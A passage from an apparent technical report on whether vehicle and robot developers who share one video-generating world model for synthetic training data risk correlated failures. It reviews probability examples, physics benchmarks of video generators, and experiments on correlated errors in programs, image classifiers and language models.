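With one shared generator, all three developers fail with probability 0.05 × 0.4³ + 0.95 × 0.001³, or about 0.0032. With three independent generators of the same quality, the probability is 0.02095³, or about 0.0000092, so sharing a generator makes joint failure about 350 times as likely.

The expected number of failing developers is 3 × 0.02095, or about 0.063 per scene type, in both cases. Sharing changes how the failures are distributed:

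| Developers that fail | One shared generator (per 100,000 scene types) | Three independent generators (per 100,000 scene types) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95,795 | 93,846 |
| Exactly one | 2,444 | 6,024 |
| Exactly two | 1,440 | 129 |
| All three | 320 | 1 |

With the shared generator, there are fewer scene types on which any company fails. If every failure does the same amount of harm regardless of what happens at other companies, the two arrangements are equally dangerous. The danger differs if someone relies on one company's system to catch what another's misses, or if a regulator would have to take all three fleets off the road at once.

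Real footage can greatly reduce the danger. If each developer adds enough of it to cut the 0.4 to 0.1, the probability of joint failure with the shared generator falls 64-fold, to 0.00005. With independent generators it also falls, to about 0.0000002, so joint failure is still about 240 times as likely with the shared generator.

The ratio moves so little because it depends mainly on how rarely the generator goes wrong. If the 0.001 is small enough to ignore, the ratio for three developers is 1/0.05², or 400, however well they correct the generator's mistakes. Readers therefore also need the probability of joint failure, because a study that reports only how much more often models fail together than independence predicts could make a well-corrected system look almost as bad as an uncorrected one.

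The comparison with three independent generators may also overstate the benefit of using separate ones. Generators from different companies probably struggle with many of the same scenes, because real footage of rare events is scarce for everybody. Suppose a tenth of scene types are hard, and every generator mishandles 41 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The average is still 5 percent. With a separately developed generator for each developer, joint failure now has a probability of about 0.00045, so sharing one generator makes it only 7 times as likely instead of 350. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result applied to the generators instead of the models trained on their output. If it holds for real generators, using several suppliers would help much less than the calculation that assumes independence suggests.

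### When a better shared generator is worth the risk

The analysis so far has assumed that the shared generator is no better than the alternatives. In practice, developers will probably choose it mainly because it is better, since its owner can train it on far more video than most of them could collect.

Pooling real data shows how sharing can be harmless. Suppose three companies each have footage of 2,000 pedestrians, and on average one pedestrian in 2,000 is under an umbrella. Each company has a 37 percent chance of having no umbrellas in its footage, and there is a 5 percent chance that all three have none. If they pool their footage, the combined dataset also has a 5 percent chance of having none, so the chance of a gap common to all three is unchanged, while each company's own chance of a gap falls from 37 to 5 percent. Popov and Littlewood reach a similar conclusion about testing. If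 tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, it can be better to run all of them on both programs than to give each program half.

Cohen and colleagues compare two models, each trained on half of a dataset, with a single model trained on all of it and used twice. In the worst case, the two weaker models fail together less often than the single stronger one fails. So even when developers can benefit from sharing all their data, sharing the finished model can be a mistake.

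A shared generator can bring a similar gain in quality. Suppose the three developers' shared generator mishandles only 1 percent of scene types, while the generators they would otherwise use independently each mishandle 5 percent. Sharing then cuts the expected number of failing developers per scene type by about three quarters, from 0.063 to 0.015. But the probability that all three fail together rises from 0.0000092 to 0.00064, about 70 times as high. The shared generator would have to mishandle no more than about one scene type in 7,000 to bring that probability back to its former level.

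Each developer has good reason to choose the better generator because doing so improves its own product. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied whether such individually sensible choices can leave a group worse off. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the remaining candidate it ranks highest. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the algorithm's second choice, without an independent evaluation of the remaining candidates.

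Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to adopt the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet the firms would hire better people on average if both kept their human evaluators. The first condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. This makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that hires second. The other condition is that this firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person.

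Suppose an algorithm starts out no better than the human evaluators and improves until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well by adopting it or keeping its own evaluator. If both firms then use the algorithm, each does only as well as a firm that keeps its human evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm. A firm does better against a less accurate rival, so both would do better if neither used the algorithm. A slight further improvement makes adopting the algorithm the best choice for each firm, but still leaves both worse off than if neither used it.

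The harm disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, because its accuracy then outweighs the lost independence. The harm also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking, the second firm does equally well with a fresh ranking or the shared one. In one example with 15 candidates and another kind of random error, sharing a ranking is better than using an equally accurate independent one.

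Where there is a loss, it can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4 percent in one case with two firms, and a fall in average value from 0.552 to 0.551 in a case with three. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study a broader version of the model in which no candidate has negative value. They prove that when every firm does what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. The proof assumes that each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without that assumption, the loss has no limit. A detector that misses most of the people in a blind spot makes a similar kind of systematic error, so the limit might not apply to the cases that matter most here.

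As in the hiring model, a developer that looks only at its own failure rate ignores how its choice affects the chance that everyone fails together. But the hiring result does not transfer directly to road safety, because firms in the model compete for a limited number of good candidates, whereas Alder's taxi seeing a pedestrian does not make that pedestrian harder for Birch's taxi to see.

The three-developer example shows when that matters. Count each developer's failure as one unit of harm, and suppose all three failing on the same scene type causes extra harm. If the shared generator mishandles 1 percent of scene types and the independent generators each mishandle 5 percent, sharing is worse for the group only if the extra harm exceeds about 76 units. If the shared generator mishandles 4 percent, it is still the better choice for each developer separately, but an extra harm of 5 units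 is enough to make sharing worse for the group.

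## Experiments on what generated data passes on to the models trained on it

The three-developer example assumed that a detector trained on a faulty generator's clips would fail on the same scenes with probability 0.4. The real figure depends on how much of the generator's error the detector learns. Recent experiments show that current generators get a lot of basic physics wrong, but that training on their video still improves the average performance of driving and robot models. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether a model learns a particular error from the video, because most of them report averages.

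### What current generators get wrong

*WorldBench* (2026) notes that developers promote world foundation models as accurate enough to supply simulated data, although few evaluations had checked this claim. Researchers have since published several tests.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video generators on pairs of pictures that look almost identical but lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box rests near the edge of a table in the first picture and sits slightly farther out in the second, where it should fall. Each generator continued each picture as a video, and two vision-language models judged what happened. A generator passed a pair only if both videos showed the right outcome, so random guessing would pass 25 percent of pairs. The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3 percent, and Cosmos3-Super averaged 13.7 percent. On the simulated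 scenes, no generator passed more than 5.3 percent.

The generators did worse than guessing because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures, in 72 percent of the real pairs and 89 percent of the simulated ones. A generator that always shows the box falling gets half the pictures right but passes no pairs. The outcome changed about as often after a shift that should have made no difference as after one that should have changed it. The scenes involve objects such as boxes, seesaws and ramps, not traffic. But if generators also show the same outcome when braking distances differ, a driving policy could learn from their video that a car always stops in time.

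*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the motion instead of judging the outcome. The researchers had eight generators make videos of 40 small experiments, such as swinging a pendulum or melting ice in a glass, and used tracking software to check whether periods, angles and water levels obeyed the relevant law. ByteDance's Seedance-2.5 scored highest, with 57.8 out of 100, and Cosmos3-Super came third with 42.5. Every video of a falling object passed a check for visual consistency, but the average score on that task was only 26.6.

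In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) compare two objects in the same video. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together. If a and b are the two arrival times, the score is

S = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Times of two and three seconds give a score of 0.8, while a score of 0.42 would mean one block took almost four times as long as the other. Alibaba's Wan2.2-14B, the best of six generators, averaged about 0.42 across eight kinds of motion. The larger Cosmos 2.5 model averaged 0.20. All six scored around 0.8 on a popular benchmark of visual quality, so a developer could not have told from the look of the video which had the better physics.

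Tests that score each video on its own can miss these faults. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) gives a Cosmos model 4.86 out of 5 for physics on WorldModelBench, which checks for violations such as objects passing through each other. A video of a box resting on a table contains no such violation, even if that box should have fallen, so a developer who filters clips for visible glitches would keep it.

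Robot scenes have both kinds of fault. *What-If World* (2026) describes robot arms morphing, lids turning into blobs and objects duplicating themselves. It also describes pairs of videos in which changing the surface friction did not change how far an object slid. In *CRONOS* (2026), the best open model produced an acceptable clip of basic rigid-body physics 36 percent of the time, and most did so less than 20 percent of the time. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) found that generators tend to smooth over abrupt events, so that a glass that should break stays intact. A robot that learned from such clips might handle glasses too roughly.

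These tests provide little evidence about traffic. In NVIDIA's results on the benchmark that *Cosmos 3* uses for its synthetic-data experiments, the pretrained Nano model scored lowest on driving among six subject areas, at 70.9 compared with 94.6 for physics. This may hint at a weakness in driving, but the questions in some areas may be harder than in others.

### Whether another generator would make the same mistakes

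If generators fail on different things, a developer can fill one generator's gaps with another's video. Gao and colleagues' results for individual tasks suggest that this would work for some faults and not for others:

| Task | Seedance-2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Cosmos3-Super | Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 93.1 |
| Reflection of a light beam | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
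| Charged spheres pushing apart | 98.3 | 97.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

Visual consistency contributes at most 15 points, so a score of 15 or less includes few or no points for physics. All eight generators got zero for physics on the ice with the stone.

Cosmos3-Super scored below 20 on 14 of the 40 tasks. Wan2.2 scored below 20 on 15, including 11 of the same 14. If the two generators' weak tasks were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about five (14 × 15/40). Cosmos 3 reuses the video encoder from a different version of Wan2.2 than the one tested, so the overlap may reflect task difficulty more than shared parts. Seedance scored below 20 on only two of the 14 and above 50 on five, so a developer leaving Cosmos would have gained much more from Seedance than from Wan2.2. The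 cutoff of 20 is arbitrary and each score rests on four videos, but the overlap is large.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also found that the generators differed widely on one task and all did poorly on another. On the sliding blocks, Google's Omni scored 0.85 and the larger Cosmos model scored 0.32, so switching generators could help a lot. On collisions in which a ball knocks a block along, no generator scored above 0.08.

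Luo and colleagues' pass rates can't settle the question, because two generators can fail the same pair of pictures in opposite ways. If one always shows the box falling and the other always shows it staying on the table, each gets a different picture wrong. Training on video from both would at least show a robot both outcomes, although not when to expect each one. If both generators always show the box falling, adding the second would not help.

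So the earlier calculation in which generators do poorly on many of the same scenes seems closer to reality than the one in which their faults are independent. Using several suppliers would still remove some faults.

### Driving models trained partly on generated video

Ren and colleagues provide the most detailed results for driving. Their generator redraws real drives in seven kinds of weather and light. They trained the same models with and without the generated clips, usually adding one for every one or two real clips, and tested them on real drives.

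Adding an equal number of generated clips to 2,000 real ones raised a lane detector's score from 0.532 to 0.566, and its score in rain from 0.458 to 0.506. But ordinary image-editing software that adds artificial rain, fog and darkness brought the rain score to 0.483, so about half of the gain in rain did not require a world foundation model.

The best mix of real and generated clips for training vehicle detectors depended on the data, so a developer can't assume that a mix that helped one detector will help another. On Waymo's public dataset, a score that penalizes errors in distance rose from 0.446 to 0.459 with one generated clip for every two real ones, then fell to 0.439 with equal numbers. Detection in fog with six cameras followed the same pattern, rising from 0.212 to 0.217 and then falling to 0.208. With a single camera and 2,000 of NVIDIA's own clips, equal numbers worked best.

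An average can also rise while one category gets worse. When Ren and colleagues added generated lidar data to 1,000 real clips, the average score over cars, buses and trucks rose from 0.240 to 0.250. Buses improved from 0.155 to 0.181, but cars fell from 0.371 to 0.366. The drop for cars is small enough to be chance. Performance on a rarer category could fall much further without anyone noticing. For example, if generated clips cut a detector's misses from 1,000 to 800 per 100,000 pedestrians, but misses among the 50 people under umbrellas rose from 2 to 20, the developer would report 20 percent fewer misses.

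Generated video can reduce a weakness that the developer knows about. Ren and colleagues noticed that the training data for their driving policy had too few pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and too few sharp left turns. They found 1,000 real clips of such scenes, set aside 400 for test sets, and used the rest for training and as the basis for 3,000 generated clips. In scenes with vulnerable road users, the average error in the predicted path fell from 0.774 to 0.692, although generated clips made up only about 2 percent of the training data. The error over all scenes hardly changed.

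These results include breakdowns by rain, fog, night and vulnerable road users, which are the conditions Ren and colleagues asked the generator to supply. A blind spot is more likely to involve something nobody thought to request, and these breakdowns would not reveal it.

This could happen because the generator receives the lane lines and other road features, a 3D box around each road user, and a caption, but not the original picture. The released dataset has box categories for people, riders and strollers, but not for wheelchairs or umbrellas. If the caption doesn't mention an umbrella either, the generator has no information that there was one. A real clip of a woman under an umbrella could therefore become seven generated clips of a woman without one, all with a correct box around her.

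### Robots trained on generated video

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used generated video to teach robots. The researchers first fine-tuned a video generator, usually Alibaba's WAN2.1, on recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. Given a picture of a new scene and an instruction such as "pour the water", the generator then produced a video of the robot doing it. Because video contains no motor commands, another network estimated from the frames how the robot must have moved. Finally, a control policy learned to produce those movements from the camera images.

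The experiment covered nine real tasks, most of them with only 10 to 13 real recordings each. Training drew on real and generated recordings equally often. With the generated recordings added, average success rose from 37 to 46 percent on a humanoid robot, from 23 to 37 percent on a Franka arm and from 21 to 46 percent on a low-cost arm.

A policy trained only on generated recordings of behaviors the robot had never practiced succeeded 43 percent of the time in a familiar room, compared with 11 percent for a policy trained only to pick things up and put them down. In unfamiliar rooms, the rates were 29 percent and zero. The robot scored 95 percent on watering flowers and 90 on hitting a keyboard, but only 15 on lighting a candle and 10 on closing a lunchbox. The low scores could come from bad video, wrong estimates of the movements, or the difficulty of the tasks themselves. Because the results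 for each task aren't broken down by conditions such as poor lighting or an unusual object, they can't show whether the policy consistently fails under one of those conditions.

Jang and colleagues also compared eight generators. They made 7,000 recordings with each, trained a separate policy on each set, and tested the policies in a simulated kitchen. Generators that followed instructions and obeyed physics better produced more successful policies. This is evidence that a generator's overall quality carries over to policies trained on its output. However, the eight were four generators, each tested before and after fine-tuning, and the versions without fine-tuning scored close to zero on following instructions. Much of the correlation may reflect whether a generator's training data included the robot.

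Fine-tuning can change a generator a great deal. After Cosmos was trained on 100 recordings of the humanoid, its success rate at following instructions involving new objects rose from 0 to 90 percent. Two developers who fine-tune the same generator for different robots could therefore end up with models whose frequent errors are quite different. Rare errors may be harder to remove, because 100 recordings are unlikely to contain many rare events.

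### Which errors a simulator's labels prevent

A bounding box taken from a simulator such as CARLA stays correct as long as the repainted pedestrian stays within the original outline. People or software that label a video afterwards may miss a dim figure or misplace its box.

A correct box doesn't help if the figure inside it looks wrong. If Cosmos draws wet raincoats as if they were dry, the detector still learns that pedestrians in the rain look like that, and it may then do badly on a real raincoat that reflects the headlights. Checking the box against the picture would not expose the problem, because the box marks the pedestrian correctly.

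Errors in motion can come from the simulator or the generator. The simulator controls how pedestrians move, so if its pedestrians never slip or turn back, the generated ones won't either, and the labels will match. The generator adds details the simulator left out, such as the swing of a coat or the spray from a tire, and these can't be checked against the labels. Such details matter little to a detector that processes one frame at a time, but they could matter more to a driving policy that uses a pedestrian's gait to predict whether they are about to cross.

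When Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt, the best generator's pass rate rose from 18.3 to 73.7 percent. So generators can often draw the right event when the prompt specifies it. The models O'Shei describes similarly use a conventional physics simulator to work out contacts and a generator to draw the result. But even with the outcome stated, the best generator failed on more than a quarter of the pairs. If a developer labels a clip "box falls" and the generator leaves the box on the table, the label is wrong as well as the video. Frame-by-frame outlines from a simulator should control the video more tightly than a sentence does, so mismatches may be rarer in practice.

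Jang and colleagues' robots have less protection, because their movement labels are estimated from the generated video itself. If the video shows a cup rising before the gripper has closed, the labels will contain the same error, and a robot that copies those movements will lift its arm too early and fail to pick up the cup.

### Following one error into a trained model

The driving and robot experiments above compare overall performance. They do not test whether a known error in a generator appears in the model trained on its output. NVIDIA's closest experiment is about an earlier step, training the generator on simulated data.

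For *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA took the pretrained Nano model and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of its five simulated datasets, and another copy on all five together. The overall score hardly moved, ranging from 0.05 points below the original to 0.12 above. The scores for individual subjects moved more:

| Simulated data added | Overall | Driving | Industry | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes | +0.09 | −0.38 | +0.26 | −0.55 |
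| Robot scenes | −0.01 | −1.03 | −1.22 | −0.47 |
| Warehouse scenes | +0.07 | +0.29 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Physical interactions | −0.05 | −1.42 | +0.85 | −0.69 |
| Human scenes | +0.12 | +0.47 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| All five | +0.10 | +0.33 | +0.13 | −0.47 |

The score for people fell every time, even when NVIDIA added the dataset made specifically to show people. NVIDIA says this is because simulators do not yet reproduce how real people look and move. If that is right, the generator picked up a weakness of the simulators, and the average score hid it. Mixing all five datasets reversed the losses in driving and industry but not the loss for people, presumably because every simulator has that weakness. This is consistent with the idea that mixing sources cancels the faults that differ between them but keeps the ones they share.

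The evidence is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests, because the changes are small and NVIDIA compared the fine-tuned copies with the original model instead of with a copy given the same amount of extra training on real video. Any narrow extra training might have lowered the score for people. NVIDIA's final model combines the simulated data with high-quality real video, which may make up for some of the loss.

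An experiment with a different kind of teacher suggests that a model need not inherit all of its source's errors. In *All-For-One*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" robot policy on camera images and on object outlines and distances estimated by large vision models. They then trained a smaller "student" policy, which saw only the camera images, partly to imitate the teacher's internal representation and partly on expert demonstrations. The student succeeded in 92.6 percent of trials on seven simulated tasks, compared with 84.6 percent for the same network trained without the teacher, and it also outperformed the teacher.

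The demonstrations probably helped, because they gave the student correct movements to copy even where the vision models were wrong. Mixing real driving footage with generated clips gives a detector a similar source of correction. But the student also had an advantage that such a detector lacks. Lee and colleagues point out that the teacher has to run the vision models while the robot is working, so their mistakes affect it directly, whereas the student doesn't use those models at all. So the student may have succeeded even though it had learned some of their errors.

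#### How much real data is enough

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to find a safe proportion of generated data for training language models. They had models write new training examples, mixed these with the original ones without filtering, and trained the models again. Performance stayed within 3 percent of the starting level when generated examples made up no more than 20 percent of the mix. Above 30 percent, it fell by 8 to 15 percent, with the largest drop in mathematics.

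Vehicle developers should not adopt 20 percent as a limit. The study is self-published by a group with no institutional affiliation. It reports that a model's confidence becomes unreliable two to three rounds of training before its accuracy drops, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment that ran only three rounds. The models also learned from their own output, which gives them little new information. A pedestrian detector trained on output from Cosmos gets information from a much larger model. Entezari and colleagues' traffic detector improved even though most of its training images were generated.

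The number of real examples may matter more than their proportion in the mix. Ren and colleagues added real footage while keeping generated clips at one third of the mix, and the benefit of the generated clips in fog shrank to about a quarter of what it had been. The detector apparently relied less on generated video once it had enough real examples. The influence of the generator's errors might shrink in the same way, but only for situations that the added footage contains. For example, adding clips without umbrellas would do little to reduce errors in detecting people under umbrellas.

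#### What filters can catch

Filtering can remove bad clips before training, but common filters are poor at detecting physics errors. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested whether four vision-language models could tell if videos obeyed the relevant physical law. The best was right 66 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 50 and 54 percent. Ren and colleagues' filter is an older model related to these and checks only for visible glitches, so the small number of clips it rejected is not a reliable estimate of how many were wrong.

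A better filter may be possible. Luo and colleagues gave an AI agent only the first picture of each scene and let it write code to measure distances. The agent predicted both outcomes correctly in 93 percent of the real pairs, far more often than any generator showed both correctly. A developer could make such a prediction for each clip and discard the clips that end differently. This would work best for events with a clear outcome, such as a fall or a collision. It would not help with a raincoat that looks too dry, and no filter can add a situation that the generator never produces.

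#### A direct test

To measure inheritance directly, a researcher could plant a known gap in the generated data. One detector would train on generated clips that include open umbrellas, and another on the same number of generated clips without them. Both would also train on the same real footage, and the researcher would then test them on real pedestrians under umbrellas. Repeating the experiment with 0, 100 and 1,000 real umbrella clips in the shared footage would show how many the second detector needs to match the first. To test an error instead of a gap, the researcher could make all the generated umbrellas transparent.

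If the detector whose generated training clips contain no umbrellas misses 20 percent of the people under them and the other detector misses 5 percent, testing both on 100 real examples is enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. But if one pedestrian in 2,000 is under an umbrella, a test set collected at random from ordinary footage needs about 200,000 pedestrians to include 100 such people. Filming actors would be much cheaper, but a developer would first have to suspect that umbrellas were a problem.

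## Experiments on whether models with shared sources fail on the same inputs

Even if Alder's detector picks up a blind spot from generated clips, Birch's may not, because Birch has its own footage and a different network. Researchers have tested whether separately built systems fail together since the 1980s, first with ordinary programs and later with image classifiers and language models. They have usually found more joint failures than they would expect if the systems failed independently. It is much harder to tell how much of the excess comes from a shared source and how much from inputs that are difficult for any system.

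### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities independently wrote their own version of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same bugs from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and, for each input, compared its 241 output values with those of a reference program.

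Six programs never failed, and the worst was wrong on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The overlap varied widely between pairs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 97 times, and they failed together on 94 inputs, compared with about 0.2 expected under independence.

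The students shared a specification but no code, and Knight and Leveson attribute the common mistakes they describe to gaps in the students' knowledge. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Other students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. Detectors from companies with no generator in common could also fail on the same inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

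Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who promoted the use of several program versions, and some of his former students argued that the experiment's programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA study their critics relied on had counted identical faults and had not tested independence. Such a count misses cases where different faults make programs fail on the same input, and many of the faults behind the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment looked unrelated.

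Later evidence favored Knight and Leveson. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led follow-up in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, those programs also did not fail independently over 921,000 inputs, and one of the critics took part in the study. Redundancy still reduced failures. The students' programs failed 70 times in 100,000 on average, while majority votes among three of them failed 4 times in 100,000.

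*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the experiment with AI agents, which produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. The 48 programs had about 18,600 failures in total, almost as many as the students' 27, which had about 19,000. The number of inputs with shared failures isn't enough to show that AI-written programs fail together less often than human-written ones, because it counts an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which forty fail, and so could hide larger clusters. The researchers trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which every agent received. Knight and Leveson used the same specification but found no ambiguity in it that explained the common faults in their programs.

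### Shared training data and shared foundation models

With machine-learning models, researchers can control more exactly what the systems share. *Picking on the Same Person* trained two or three models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one arm the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other each learned from a separate sample of the same population. The researchers divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if the models failed independently.

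That ratio was usually higher when the models shared a sample, but the error rates in the two arms were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. The two arms became more alike as the samples grew, because large samples from one population contain much the same information.

Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. The researchers trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and text from the web, and others had the same design but started from random weights. The models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than the CLIP-based models did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training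 kept the others from doing so. If that is right, a shared generator could reduce joint failures among companies whose own footage has the same gaps.

How developers adapted a shared model also affected how much failures overlapped. Failures overlapped more among models that kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only a final layer than among models that retrained the whole network. But the proportion of unchanged weights is a poor predictor of overlap. In experiments on text, one method left 99.92 percent of the weights unchanged and produced about as much overlap as changing all of them. These experiments compared failures across groups of texts because the models were never given the same texts. So two companies that add small control branches to a frozen generator, as Ren and colleagues did, would not necessarily get more similar errors than two that retrain it completely.

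Li, Sarna and Lin, who all work for insurers, studied three kinds of sharing in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). Insurers could face many claims at once if their customers' models failed together. The first experiment trained different kinds of model on the same data. On a set of small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other models, so similar design apparently mattered a good deal. The experiment can't show how much the shared dataset mattered, because every model learned from it. In the second experiment, eight models of one design, each missing a different input variable, predicted house prices with moderately to strongly correlated errors.

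The third scenario sounds closest to sharing a generator. The researchers fine-tuned several pretrained networks on different image datasets, including satellite pictures, clothes and handwritten digits. Networks with a low average error on one dataset often had a low average error on the others.

But two models' average error rates can be correlated across generators even if the models don't fail on the same inputs. For example, Alder might train a pedestrian detector and Birch a traffic-sign detector, each trying the same three generators. If Alder's error rates are 2, 4 and 6 percent and Birch's are 3, 6 and 9 percent, the averages are perfectly correlated, even though nobody has compared the detectors on any individual picture. Li and colleagues' result supports the idea that a better source gives better models on average, as Jang and colleagues found for robots, but it provides no evidence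 that models with the same source fail on the same inputs.

### Image classifiers trained on the same or different pictures

Vision researchers often compare classifiers by their error consistency, κ. Two classifiers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If c_obs is how often they agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their errors were independent, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

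A κ of 1 means that the errors coincide perfectly, and a κ of 0 means that they overlap no more than expected by chance. For two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time, the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If both are wrong on 5 percent of pictures instead of the expected 1 percent, they agree on 90 percent, and κ is 0.44.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied this measure to 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that networks trained with labels and networks trained without them also made errors on the same pictures. Different designs and training methods apparently added little variety to the errors when the networks were trained on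 the same photographs.

Changing the photographs had a larger effect. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, in which software has repainted the photographs to look like works of art. Their errors were less consistent with each other than those of two networks of different designs trained on ordinary ImageNet. The weather recipes also repaint real pictures. The result suggests that repainting can change which pictures a model gets wrong, although adding rain to a street changes the picture less than redoing a dog in the style of an oil painting.

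Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 classifiers. They paired one standard network with others that differed in starting weights, settings, design, training objective or dataset, and counted the pictures that exactly one network in each pair got right. This count does not subtract chance agreement, so they limited most comparisons to networks with accuracies between 74 and 78 percent. If two networks are each wrong on 24 percent of pictures, raising the share that exactly one gets wrong from 20 to 30 percent lowers the share that both get wrong from 14 to 9 percent.

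Errors overlapped least when the networks had learned from different datasets. Combining the standard network (76.5 percent accurate) with a very differently trained one (75.5 percent) gave 83.4 percent accuracy. The standard network was better on nature pictures, and a version of CLIP was better on human-made objects. However, the pairs with the least overlap tended to differ in both dataset and training objective, so the difference in datasets may not fully explain the result. Generators from different companies may also have learned from more similar material than these networks did.

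Hard pictures limit what any of these changes can achieve. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) describes 13 variants of one network, all trained on ImageNet. All 13 were right on 48.2 percent of the test pictures and wrong on 14.3 percent. On the remaining 37.5 percent, some variants were right and others wrong. Some of the pictures that all 13 missed may be too ambiguous for any network. Others may be hard only because ImageNet has few pictures like them. Comparing networks that all learned from ImageNet can't separate these two explanations.

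A generator can also help find failures that models share. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) generated pictures that particular networks misclassified, and networks with other designs often failed on them too. Stronger pretraining reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

### Do better models fail together anyway?

A shared generator would add little risk if good models from different companies already made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm (71 models), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models), the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More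 accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they had different makers and designs.

Whether accuracy or a common origin better predicts agreement between models depends on the leaderboard. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average ones, while having the same maker adds only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, which has more models and better records of how developers built them, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, the same maker adds 6.6 and the same base architecture adds 7.6. Training on a shared generator's output might likewise add to the correlation that models already have.

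Some of the correlation between different companies' models may come from undisclosed sharing. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. If one exists, the regression wrongly treats them as unrelated.

Kim and colleagues' measure is also a poor fit for pedestrian detection. It is the percentage of questions both models got wrong on which they chose the same wrong answer. Two detectors that both miss a pedestrian have always made the same mistake, so they would score 100 percent even if they both missed only one pedestrian in a billion. Their developers need to know how often both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

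#### When difficulty explains too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analyzed the same leaderboards again and allowed for some questions being harder than others. In their model, the probability that language model j is right on item i is

P = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i is how strongly ability affects the result. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual results and checked whether the differences were correlated between pairs of models. Most of the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

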